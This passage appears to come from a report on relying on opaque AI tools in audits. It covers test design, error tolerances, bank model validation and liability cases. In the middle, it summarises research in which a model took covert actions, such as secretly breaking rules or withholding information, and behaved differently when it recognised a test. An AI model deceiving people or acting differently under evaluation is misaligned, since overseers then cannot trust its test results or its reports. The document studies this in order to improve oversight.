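The model can refer passages it classifies with low confidence to an auditor, but otherwise nobody reviews its classifications contract by contract. The team checks whether the overall output is consistent with what it knows about the client. While testing the selected contracts, the team also looks for signs that the tool has sorted contracts badly.

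The FRC reasons that, because people do not normally correct the tool's work, its performance in tests is a good proxy for its performance on real audits. There is some logic to this, since tests of the software alone would be a poor guide to the final result if auditors corrected some of its mistakes and introduced others. But the inference also depends on the client's contracts resembling the test contracts and on the software staying the same. Without contract-by-contract review, the team is less likely to notice if either condition fails.

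This tool is less opaque than the partner's. Auditors can see which indicators a contract showed, and specialists helped set the weights. The scoring step is close to what Rudin recommends, and only the reading and evaluation are opaque. This division seems sensible because the firm can justify the weights by argument and the model's reading by tests. The main weakness is that the model can miss a clause, which leaves no citation for auditors to check.

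Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who belonged to a working group that contributed to the FRC's guidance, says in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that nobody can guarantee the right output every time. A firm therefore has to decide how many errors it can accept.

### How much can the tool miss?

The FRC gives no figures for its example and leaves the tolerance to professional judgement. The figures below are invented for illustration.

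Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. A standard way to think about it is as a product:

audit risk = risk that a misstatement exists × risk that the audit misses it

Suppose the firm will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent and puts the risk of a misstatement in revenue at 50 per cent. Its procedures may then miss at most 10 per cent of misstatements, because 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

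Suppose the tool selects 90 per cent of misstated contracts and the team's tests catch 95 per cent of the misstatements in the selected contracts. Together they catch 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, and miss 14.5 per cent, which exceeds the 10 per cent limit even though each rate looks good by itself. Even perfect testing of the selected contracts would only just meet the limit, because the tool alone would miss 10 per cent.

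The firm could lower the threshold so that the tool selects 95 per cent of the misstated contracts, but the team might then have to test 120 contracts instead of 40. Or it could add a second procedure, such as comparing recorded revenue with cash that customers paid after the year end. To bring the total within the limit, this procedure would have to catch at least 31 per cent of what the first one missed.

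| Illustrative approach | Misstatements missed | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selects 90%, tests catch 95% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Lower threshold: tool selects 95%, tests catch 95% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Original threshold, plus a second procedure that catches half of what the first missed | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Original threshold, plus a second procedure that catches a fifth of what the first missed | 11.6% | 5.8% |

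The last two rows could describe the same second procedure. It might catch half of all misstatements but only a fifth of those the tool missed, because the same unusual contracts are hard for both to check. A firm that multiplied the two procedures' overall failure rates would wrongly conclude that it had met its target.

The calculation also assumes the misstatement is in a single contract. If the same error affects several contracts, the tool has more chances to select one of them, unless they all contain wording it cannot handle.

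### How many tests are enough?

The 90 per cent in that example would be an estimate from tests. If a tool makes no errors in a set of representative tests, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of tests. After 300 tests without an error, the limit is about 1 per cent.

The reasoning is the same as for the partner's random sample of 60 contracts. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct results is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tool with a 1 per cent error rate would have slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 tests without an error. One error in the 300 raises the limit on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to about 2.1 per cent.

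To learn how many misstated contracts the tool misses, the firm must test it on misstated contracts. If 1 per cent of contracts are misstated, a tool that never selects anything will be right 99 per cent of the time. A random sample of 300 will contain only about three misstated contracts, and a tool that selects all three could still, at 95 per cent confidence, miss up to 63 per cent of misstated contracts. To show at the same level of confidence that the tool misses fewer than 5 per cent, it would have to select every one of about 60 misstated contracts. The firm may not have that many real examples, and contracts that its staff invent may be easier to classify than real ones.

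The tests also have to be independent of each other and of the tool's development. Three hundred contracts that follow the same five templates provide much less evidence than 300 different ones. The FRC sensibly accepts that firms may use test results to improve a tool's design and then retest it. But once developers have rewritten the prompts to fix failures on a set of contracts, a perfect score on that set shows little. The firm needs to run the final test on contracts that the developers have not seen.

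Someone has to decide what counts as an error in a test. The FRC expects that tests of language models will often be qualitative and suggests that structured criteria can reduce bias and inconsistency. Without such criteria, a result of "no errors" might just mean that the marker was lenient.

### When good test results mislead

The FRC suggests that firms test unusual cases and known weaknesses as well as normal use. A firm can estimate the error rate in ordinary work from a representative sample, but that sample may not include the one strange contract that distorts the accounts. Testing many difficult contracts helps the firm find weaknesses, though it does not measure the ordinary error rate. Neither kind of test protects much against a dishonest client. Managers who know that refund clauses raise the score could leave the refund out of the contract and promise it by email.

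Test results also apply only to the version that the firm tested. The FRC lists reasons a firm might recertify a tool, including an update that materially alters its performance, a materially different use, observed problems, new standards and the passage of time. But a firm may have to test an update to find out whether it altered performance. The vendor may also decide when updates happen. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, told ICAEW that most AI tools in auditing are features that vendors have added to existing products. A firm can ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to give notice of changes, and it can keep a private set of test contracts to run on each new version. It should not simply add 50 clean tests of the new version to 300 of the old one.

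Some firms release a tool to a few teams before fully certifying it. The FRC notes that these teams often carry out the usual procedure in full alongside the AI. This is expensive, but it compares the tool with human auditors on real contracts, which is probably better evidence than any test set.

Another safeguard is to have one language model review another's work. The FRC suggests using different models, since their capabilities and biases may differ. But different models may also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had developed them. The 60 per cent figure may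 not apply to other tasks, such as reading contracts. Still, a firm should measure how many of the first model's errors the second one catches, rather than assume that the two models fail independently.

Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this and more common when they made them less aware, so some of the improvement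 may have depended on the model recognising the test. Later that month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that some kinds of misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test.

Both sets of experiments concerned deception and misconduct, not accuracy in reading documents. There is no obvious reason a model would read a refund clause more carefully in a test. The finding matters more for a tool that can take actions and might skip steps or hide a failure. A simple precaution in either case is to mix contracts with known answers into real work, so that the test cases look like the others.

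### Outputs that anyone can check

Matthias objected that a tool that performs well on average can still be wrong in the case at hand. For some outputs, a person can avoid this problem by checking the result directly instead of relying on the tool's record.

Mathematics has the clearest examples. Lean is a formal language for writing proofs that lets a computer check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If an AI model writes a Lean proof that passes this check, a mathematician can accept the theorem without understanding the argument or trusting the model. If the model writes its proof in ordinary prose, the mathematician has to work through the argument, rely on someone else who has, or trust the model's record on other problems.

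Even with Lean, a person has to confirm that the proof does not depend on an extra assumption and that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because a valid proof of a slightly different theorem would be no help.

Some audit work is also easy to check. If a tool matches invoices to bank receipts, a simple program can confirm that the amounts and reference numbers agree, however the tool found the matches. But just as Lean cannot confirm that the theorem is the intended one, the program cannot confirm that the client supplied every invoice. A low risk score is harder to check, because the only way to confirm that a contract contains nothing unusual is to read it. Nobody can check a forecast that the client will survive the coming year until the year is over. A firm should prefer a tool whose output an auditor can check, even if another tool scores slightly better in tests.

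### How banks validate their models

Banks have long had to justify relying on complicated models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk called SR 11-7. US banking regulators replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the same conceptual structure, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026).

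Validation under the 2026 guidance has three components. Reviewers assess the model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. They compare its outputs with what later happened. The bank also monitors the model in use, in case products, customers or markets change. The regulators accept that evaluating the theoretical construction of some models may be impractical, and suggest measures of interpretability or comparison with other models instead.

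This precedent only partly supports London. The regulators give testing and results a great deal of weight, but they still expect some understanding of the model. Even when a vendor keeps its code and data secret, they consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data. The FRC is slightly more permissive about components that a firm cannot inspect.

The bank guidance also calls for "effective challenge" from objective experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. The FRC's example is less clear about independence. Technical specialists advise on the weights and the threshold, and the certification team then works with the relevant technical teams to judge whether both are appropriate. If the same people do both, they are partly judging their own advice. The bank regulators also want banks to consider risks across several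 models, including those that arise when models share data, assumptions or methods.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so it does not cover the kind of model that reads contracts in the FRC's example. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

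The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners, which creates no new duties for banks. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based program that can start payments may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its vendor changes it. Explainability is one of seven factors examiners may use to rate a system's risk, so its absence is not an automatic failure for the bank.

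Auditors cannot check AI recommendations against real outcomes as easily as lenders can. A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but an audit firm may never learn about a misstatement that everyone missed. Lenders have a similar problem with the applicants they reject, since they do not see whether those people would have repaid. They can reduce it by approving a few applicants who fall below the cut-off and tracking whether they repay.

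An audit firm could do much the same by having staff on each engagement read a few randomly chosen contracts that the tool did not select. Twenty contracts from one client would be weak evidence, but if 150 teams each read 20 and found nothing wrong, the firm would have 3,000 clean results. If the engagements were typical, the rule of three would then give the firm 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of the unselected contracts contained a problem those readers could have found.

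## Who is liable when a signed decision that relied on AI proves wrong?

Even a well-tested tool will eventually miss a bad contract. Suppose it misses one that lets the client's largest customer return $80 million of goods, and the engagement partner signs a clean opinion on accounts that count the $80 million as revenue. When the client corrects its accounts, the share price falls by a third, and investors who bought at the higher price want compensation.

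Whether investors can get compensation from the audit firm depends on which claim they can bring. Some claims require proof only of carelessness, and others require proof of something close to dishonesty. In the UK, most investors have no claim against the auditor at all. Courts have rarely applied these rules to opaque AI tools, so lawyers have to reason from older cases.

### Negligence, step by step

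A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of the standard of care, and so caused a loss that the law will compensate.

Whether a signer owes someone a duty of care depends on the relationship between them. A doctor owes one to the patient, and an auditor owes one to the client company. Courts are much more reluctant to find that an auditor owes a duty to investors, because anyone can read a set of accounts and trade on them. AI hardly changes this for the signer, who cannot hand the duty to a machine. It does make the developer another possible defendant, but a developer that never dealt with the patient or the investor can argue that it owed them no duty.

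The standard of care is more open to change. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), English courts have asked whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted as the defendant did, and since *Bolitho* (1997) a judge may reject even a common practice if it has no logical basis. US courts also rely heavily on expert evidence about what competent practitioners do. A UK audit firm would therefore point to ISA 220, its own approval process and the FRC's guidance, which accepts components that a firm cannot inspect. The guidance is good evidence of what responsible auditors do, though it is not law. A judge could more easily reject a habit of accepting risk scores without testing any of the unselected contracts, even if many firms shared it.

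To prove a breach, the claimant has to show more than a missed contract, since competent auditors miss things too. The claimant's lawyers would look for ordinary failings, such as a team using the tool on Polish contracts when the firm had approved it for English ones, or nobody acting on a test report's warning about refund clauses. They can prove these without anyone explaining the model. The lack of an explanation probably hurts the defence more. A partner who picked 40 contracts personally can tell the court why they looked risky, but one who used the tool has to defend the choice with evidence that the tool is reliable, and will struggle if the firm did not keep that evidence.

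Even after a clear breach, a claim fails on causation unless proper work would probably have prevented the loss. Suppose the team carelessly used an unapproved tool when it should have checked a random sample of 60 of the client's 3,000 contracts. That sample had only a 2 per cent chance of including the bad contract, so the carelessness probably made no difference. But if a competent auditor would have tested every contract above $50 million, they would have read the bad contract, which was worth $80 million, and the investor's case would be much stronger. The court does not need to know how the model works to compare what happened with what a competent auditor would have found. The comparison can be harder in medicine, because a radiologist who looked at a scan after the AI had marked it as clear may not know what they would have seen otherwise.

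Finally, the court decides how much of the loss to compensate. The sums can be large. *BDO Denies Botching Audits And Costing Insurer $100M* (Beaver, 2026) reports that BDO is defending a claim that it negligently issued clean opinions on a collapsed insurer, causing more than $100 million in losses and liquidation costs. The client may have to bear part of the loss if it was careless too. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held the auditors liable for the cost of negligent accounting advice but kept a 50 per cent reduction for the society's own negligence. A client that gave the audit tool an incomplete archive might face a similar reduction.

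### Following or rejecting the advice

The standard of care is easiest to apply where it calls for a particular course of action, as it often does in medicine. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out eight cases, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. In four of them the patient gets the right treatment, so there is no injury and no liability. The table gives the other four, and its last column extends the reasoning to a future in which competent doctors are expected to follow the AI.

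| AI's advice | What the doctor does | Liable if standard care is the test? | Liable if following the AI becomes the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | Rejects it | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care, but wrong | Follows it | No | No |
| Non-standard care, and right | Rejects it | No | Probably |
| Non-standard care, but wrong | Follows it | Yes | Probably not |

Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 mg and the AI recommends 50 mg for an unusual patient. A doctor who gives 50 mg and harms the patient could be held liable, but one who gives 10 mg is protected even if the AI was right and the patient dies because the dose was too low. The legally safest course for doctors is therefore to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. As MedTech Dive noted in its summary of the article, this may forgo the benefit of a system that outperforms people. A more accurate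 tool is most valuable when it correctly departs from standard care.

The two changes in the last column need not happen together. In a passage quoted by HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected reliance on AI to become a defence for departing from standard care well before courts held doctors liable for rejecting its advice. Between those two changes, a doctor might avoid liability whether they followed the AI's advice or rejected it. That would encourage doctors to use their judgement, but an injured patient might have nobody to sue except the developer.

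Courts can also require a precaution before most of a profession has adopted it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most of the industry did not yet supply them. Judges usually defer more to medical custom than to shipping custom. Still, if an AI system reliably caught tumours that radiologists missed, a hospital could not be sure that low adoption would remain a good defence for not using it.

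The grid assumes that everyone knows what standard care is. That works for a drug dose but less well for a scan or an audit, where the standard describes how carefully to work and leaves much to judgement. Mock jurors have also not always judged doctors as the grid predicts. Its main lesson still applies to the engagement partner, who is legally safest doing all the usual tests and treating the contract tool's selections as an extra. A partner who drops the usual test of the largest contracts because the tool scored them as low risk is much more exposed to liability, although dropping such tests may be how the tool saves the most money.

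### Section 11 and the auditor's defence

Investors in US public companies usually sue under the securities laws. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers registration statements, the documents that companies file before offering securities to the public. If a registration statement contains a material misstatement, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the underwriters and any accountant who agreed to be named as having certified part of it. Section 11 also covers an annual audit opinion when the registration statement includes the audited accounts or incorporates them by reference.

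Buyers don't have to prove that anyone intended to mislead them. The company has almost no defence, but the auditor escapes liability if it proves that, after a reasonable investigation, it had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the part it certified was true and not misleading. Under the statute, the standard of reasonableness is the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property.

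Section 11 reverses the burden of proof on the issue that an unexplained tool makes most difficult. In a negligence claim, the investor has to show that the firm was careless to rely on the tool, whereas under section 11 the firm has to show that it investigated reasonably. A firm could make a good case if it had test results, records of the version used, and a random sample of the unselected contracts that turned up no problems. A firm that approved the tool after a sales demonstration would have little evidence to offer, even if the tool was excellent.

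The auditor also cannot treat the tool as an expert. Section 11 makes it easier for directors and underwriters to defend their reliance on the parts that a named expert certified, which is one reason they value the auditor's signature. The vendor of an audit tool is not a named expert and has certified nothing, so relying on its tool does not give the auditor the same protection. For the same reason, buyers of the securities generally cannot sue the vendor under Section 11.

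### When an honest opinion misleads

An audit report expresses an opinion, and the auditor may have sincerely held it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015) is the leading decision on when an opinion can still create liability under section 11. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued too.

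The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But an opinion can create liability if the speaker did not believe it, or if it includes a false supporting fact. It can also mislead if the speaker omits material facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. An investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful expects the company to have made a meaningful legal inquiry, so the company may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. It would not mislead them merely by failing to mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues had none.

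The Court was discussing companies that issue securities, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to auditors. In a standard US audit report, the auditor says it believes the audit provides a reasonable basis for the opinion. Whether unexplained AI output makes that statement misleading would depend on the rest of the audit work.

If the firm tested the tool and the team sampled the contracts the tool did not select, the partner probably misleads no one by signing without being able to explain the ranking. Reasonable investors take account of an industry's customs, and US audit standards don't require an explanation of each output. If the partner relied on scores from an untested tool, the basis for the opinion looks more like the "mere intuition" that the Court contrasted with a proper inquiry. The partner's position is worse still if the firm had test results showing that the tool missed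 refund clauses, because one of the Court's examples of a misleading omission was ignoring a lawyer's contrary advice.

An investor cannot win just by showing that the auditor did not disclose its use of AI. The Court required claimants to identify particular facts about the speaker's inquiry or knowledge, which it called "no small task". It also noted that a more specific opinion suggests a more detailed investigation. US audit reports often describe how the auditor dealt with especially difficult matters. If a firm wrote there that it had analysed every customer contract, readers could reasonably expect more than unchecked output from a language model.

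### Rule 10b-5 and the AmTrust case

Investors who bought shares in ordinary trading usually sue under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They must prove a material misstatement, their reliance on it, a loss that it caused, and scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Their complaint must support an inference of scienter at least as strong as any innocent explanation.

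In *New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity and Pension Funds v. AmTrust* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the defendant knew of the danger or it was so obvious that they must have known. Even serious negligence does not qualify. A partner who honestly trusted a tool too much would therefore have a good defence, unless they had watched it fail and signed anyway.

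AmTrust, a large insurer, restated five years of results in April 2017 because it had recorded some warranty revenue too early and some bonuses in the wrong years. Investors alleged that partners at BDO, its former auditor, had signed the opinion on the 2013 accounts before the audit was complete and had signed some workpapers without reading them. Their complaint also drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report that auditors had loaded unfinished documents into the firm's software to get the right time stamp. BDO's auditors later finished the work and concluded that the opinion did not need to change. No trial has tested the investors' allegations, but the SEC suspended three BDO auditors over the 2013 audit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Value of Public Company Audits at Stake in BDO High Court Appeal*.

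The appeals court ruled in 2023 that the alleged misstatements in the audit opinion were not material, then reversed itself in October 2024. By certifying that it had followed PCAOB standards, BDO told investors that the accounts were reliable, and it could not have issued a clean opinion without that certification. The investors did not have to connect the false certification to any particular error in the accounts. The court did not create a fixed test of materiality, but Carlton Fields' *Justices BDO Denial May Allow for Increased Auditor Liability* argues that the ruling makes such claims harder to dismiss early.

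The US Supreme Court declined to hear BDO's appeal in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *BDO Faces AmTrust Investor Class in Suit Claiming Shoddy Audit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge allowed the investors to sue BDO as a class, while AmTrust and its underwriters were settling the claims against them for $19 million. The judge found that nearly all the evidence supported the view that the alleged misstatements had affected the share price.

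The ruling matters for AI because a statement about how an audit was done can be false even if later work supports the numbers. Suppose a partner electronically signs off 4,000 AI contract summaries in an afternoon, and the software records that the partner opened only 30 of them. If the standards required a real review, the statement that the audit complied with them would be hard to defend, even if the summaries were accurate. AI audit platforms keep detailed records of who opened what, so investors may find it easier to prove that a review didn't happen than they did with paper files.

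A federal court in Delaware took a similar approach in *Levy v. Luo*, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2025). The court held that investors had adequately alleged that BDO did not sincerely believe its opinion, because they alleged that BDO knew which standards required it to examine certain transactions and did not comply. By that reasoning, a firm would be at risk if it projected the results of AI-picked items while knowing that AS 1105 barred auditors from projecting the results of hand-picked ones.

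The AmTrust ruling was more favorable to company officers. Investors had also sued over the chief executive's and finance chief's Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, but the Second Circuit treated these as opinions, partly because they included the words "based on my knowledge". Apart from the certificates having proved wrong, the investors had given no facts showing that the officers made no meaningful inquiry. The finance chief with an opaque loan-loss model would benefit from the same reasoning if they had made some real inquiry into the model.

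Few of these cases succeed. In March 2026, a New York federal court dismissed section 10(b) claims against several EY firms and an audit partner, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). The same month, Deloitte agreed to finalise a $34 million settlement with investors in Scana, a utility that had abandoned a nuclear power project. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) describes the settlement as one of the largest of its kind in a decade. The investors accused Deloitte of dismissing a whistleblower's warning and disregarding evidence that appeared to support it. Deloitte said it stood behind its work.

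Bloomberg Government reports that investors suing auditors do better when they can show that the auditors ignored clear warnings. An AI tool that flags 2,000 transactions produces 2,000 written warnings, and the audit team will dismiss most of them for good reason. If a dismissed transaction turns out to be fraudulent, the firm may look worse than if it had never used the tool. A short note on why the team cleared each flag would help, but writing 2,000 notes would use up some of the time the tool saved.

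Negligence remains an alternative where state law allows it. New York courts have generally required investors to show something close to a direct relationship with the auditor. Arbitrators nevertheless awarded about $9 million to investors in Platinum Partners, a failed hedge fund that BDO had audited. The judge who upheld the award reasoned that the finding that the audits were problematic itself suggested that BDO had caused the losses, as quoted in Accounting Today's *BDO faces investor lawsuit that could impact other firms*. As of April 2026, BDO had appealed the ruling.

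### The position in the UK

Investors find it harder to sue auditors successfully in the UK. Caparo, a shareholder in Fidelity, bought more shares and then took the company over, relying on accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. It claimed that the accounts should have shown a loss of more than £400,000 and that the auditors had been negligent. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an existing shareholder buying more shares or as a new investor. The law requires an audit so that shareholders as a body can oversee the company, not to help individuals choose investments.

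An auditor can still take on a duty to a particular outsider, such as a bank it knows will rely on the accounts when deciding on a loan. UK audit reports usually include a paragraph disclaiming responsibility to anyone except the shareholders as a body, to make it harder for outsiders to sue. That paragraph would protect the partner in the contract example from most investors, whatever the AI tool did.

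A company can sue its auditor, and if the company collapses, its liquidators can sue in its name. The liquidators of Carillion, a construction company that failed in 2018, claimed £1.3 billion from its auditor, KPMG, which settled in 2023 for an undisclosed sum.

The regulator may be a bigger threat to the partner personally. In 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its Carillion audits, after a discount for co-operation and admissions. It also fined the lead partner £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years. The FRC has to show that the auditor breached the applicable requirements, but not that an investor lost money. A partner who relied on a tool without adequate evidence could therefore face a penalty even if the accounts were right, although the FRC is much more likely to investigate after a company collapses.

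In the US, this threat has weakened. Bloomberg Government reports that the SEC and PCAOB brought 39 enforcement cases against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than the year before.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have punished lawyers far more often than auditors or doctors for relying on AI, largely because judges can easily see a lawyer's error. Rule 11 requires the signing lawyer to make an objectively reasonable inquiry, so sincerely believing that an invented case is real is no excuse. The court can also sanction the lawyer's firm, but the penalty should be no greater than needed to deter others from doing the same.

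*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York, was an early case. A lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT, which produced fictitious decisions, and a colleague at his firm signed the brief without reading any of the cases. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the two lawyers stood by the citations and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge found bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. He suggested that the outcome might have been different if they had admitted the problem promptly.

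The signer in that case had relied on a colleague, a defence English judges have also dealt with. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) concerned a homelessness claim in which a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases. She denied knowingly using AI. An earlier judge could not determine whether she had used it, but ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. The law centre, an overstretched charity, had relied on her expertise and did not normally check barristers' citations.

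The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research. It compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. In one of the two cases it heard together, a solicitor had relied on legal research his own client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. In the other, the court found that the threshold for contempt proceedings against a barrister was met but decided not to start them. It warned that public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response in future.

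In March 2026 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 over fictitious citations in a custody dispute, Bloomberg Law reports. The trial judge had approved an order that relied on them. The appeals court acknowledged the error but upheld the order because the other side had not objected in time, and the fine did nothing to help that side.

California's legislature has considered how much of the checking the signer must do personally. A bill awaiting final votes in early August 2026 would have required lawyers who sign filings to "personally read" and verify every citation, whether or not they used AI. A litigation partner objected that lawyers have long worked in teams. The bill's sponsor said he planned to require only that "an attorney" do the checking. That version would be closer to audit practice, in which the engagement partner can rely on a manager's review.

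Rulings on software that finds relevant documents in large lawsuits are a better guide to how courts would treat an opaque ranking than rulings on invented cases, since any lawyer can look up a citation in a minute. The software learns from examples that lawyers have marked, then ranks perhaps a million documents, and the lawyers may be unable to say why it ranked one above another. US lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before they sign their responses to document requests. US courts have accepted the use of this software since *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), and an English court approved it in 2016. Lawyers typically check the results by reading random samples of the documents the software rejected, much as an audit team can sample the contracts its tool did not select.

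### Passing the loss to the developer

An audit firm or hospital that has to pay will want to recover the money from the company that built the tool, but the contract usually makes this difficult. Standard software terms disclaim any promise of accurate output and cap the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. If a firm pays $300,000 a year for the tool and settles with investors for $30 million, such a cap limits its recovery to 1 per cent of the settlement.

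Some large AI developers promise to indemnify business customers, meaning they will cover what a customer has to pay to someone else. These promises mostly apply to claims that the output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, and would not cover an audit that missed a refund clause. A large firm may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap or an indemnity for specified failures, but a small practice usually has to accept the vendor's terms. A few medical AI developers have volunteered to accept liability for their systems' errors.

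Suing outside the contract is also hard when the loss is purely financial. Many US states bar negligence claims against a manufacturer for such losses. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion of liability in a vendor's standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for a large business that understood the contract.

The EU has made it easier to sue the developer for physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The developer can also be liable for defects caused by later updates under its control.

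The Directive addresses opacity. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer fails to comply. If the product's technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the developer has to rebut the presumption. According to the recitals, claimants can demonstrate this difficulty without explaining the AI system's particular characteristics.

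Suppose a patient in Germany dies after an AI system marks a scan as clear despite a tumour and a radiologist signs the report. The family might show that the system missed similar tumours in other patients, and the developer would then have to prove that a defect did not cause the death. The radiologist's signature does not reduce the developer's liability to the family, though the developer may be able to claim a contribution from the hospital.

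None of this would help the investors in the contract example. The Directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim under it. The vendor of an audit tool therefore faces a much smaller risk of liability under it than the developer of a diagnostic system.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in ordinary negligence claims involving AI. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year. The withdrawal has limited effect on professional sign-off because the proposal's recitals excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision, on the grounds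 that the person's conduct is easier to trace.

### Insurers' exclusions

Professionals who cannot pass a loss to the developer usually rely on their insurer, but some insurers have begun to limit what they cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities linked to AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, released optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026.

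Berkley's exclusion matters more to certifiers because the insurer drafted it for professional liability and directors' and officers' policies. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI, however careful that use was. An audit firm whose policy includes the exclusion could therefore lose cover for a claim even if its partner had reasonable grounds for trusting the tool. The exclusion might also give a firm a reason not to record its use of AI, although the audit standards require that record.

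A signer can lose insurance cover for work already done, because professional liability policies normally cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the professional did the work. If a firm signs an AI-assisted audit in 2026 and its insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2028, an investor's claim in 2029 may not be covered. English solicitors have more protection, because their regulator sets minimum policy terms and limits what insurers can exclude.

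## How do jurors, peers and clients judge a professional who used AI?

Courts have issued few rulings on reliance on AI, so insurers and lawyers have little evidence for estimating what a claim is worth. Researchers have tried to provide some by asking members of the public to decide fictional lawsuits as if they were jurors. The researchers randomly vary one or two details, such as whether the professional followed the AI's advice, so any consistent difference in the verdicts should come from those details.

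All these stories involve harm, because otherwise there would be no lawsuit. The experiments therefore show how people judge professionals who turned out to be wrong. Colleagues and clients also judge professionals for using AI, often before anyone knows whether the work was right.

### Rejecting advice that turns out to be right

Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave actual jurors a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit. In some versions, the auditor had used a decision aid, a tool that recommends what to do. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible for the failure than one who had not used it, and an auditor who followed it less responsible, even though its recommendation had been wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference.

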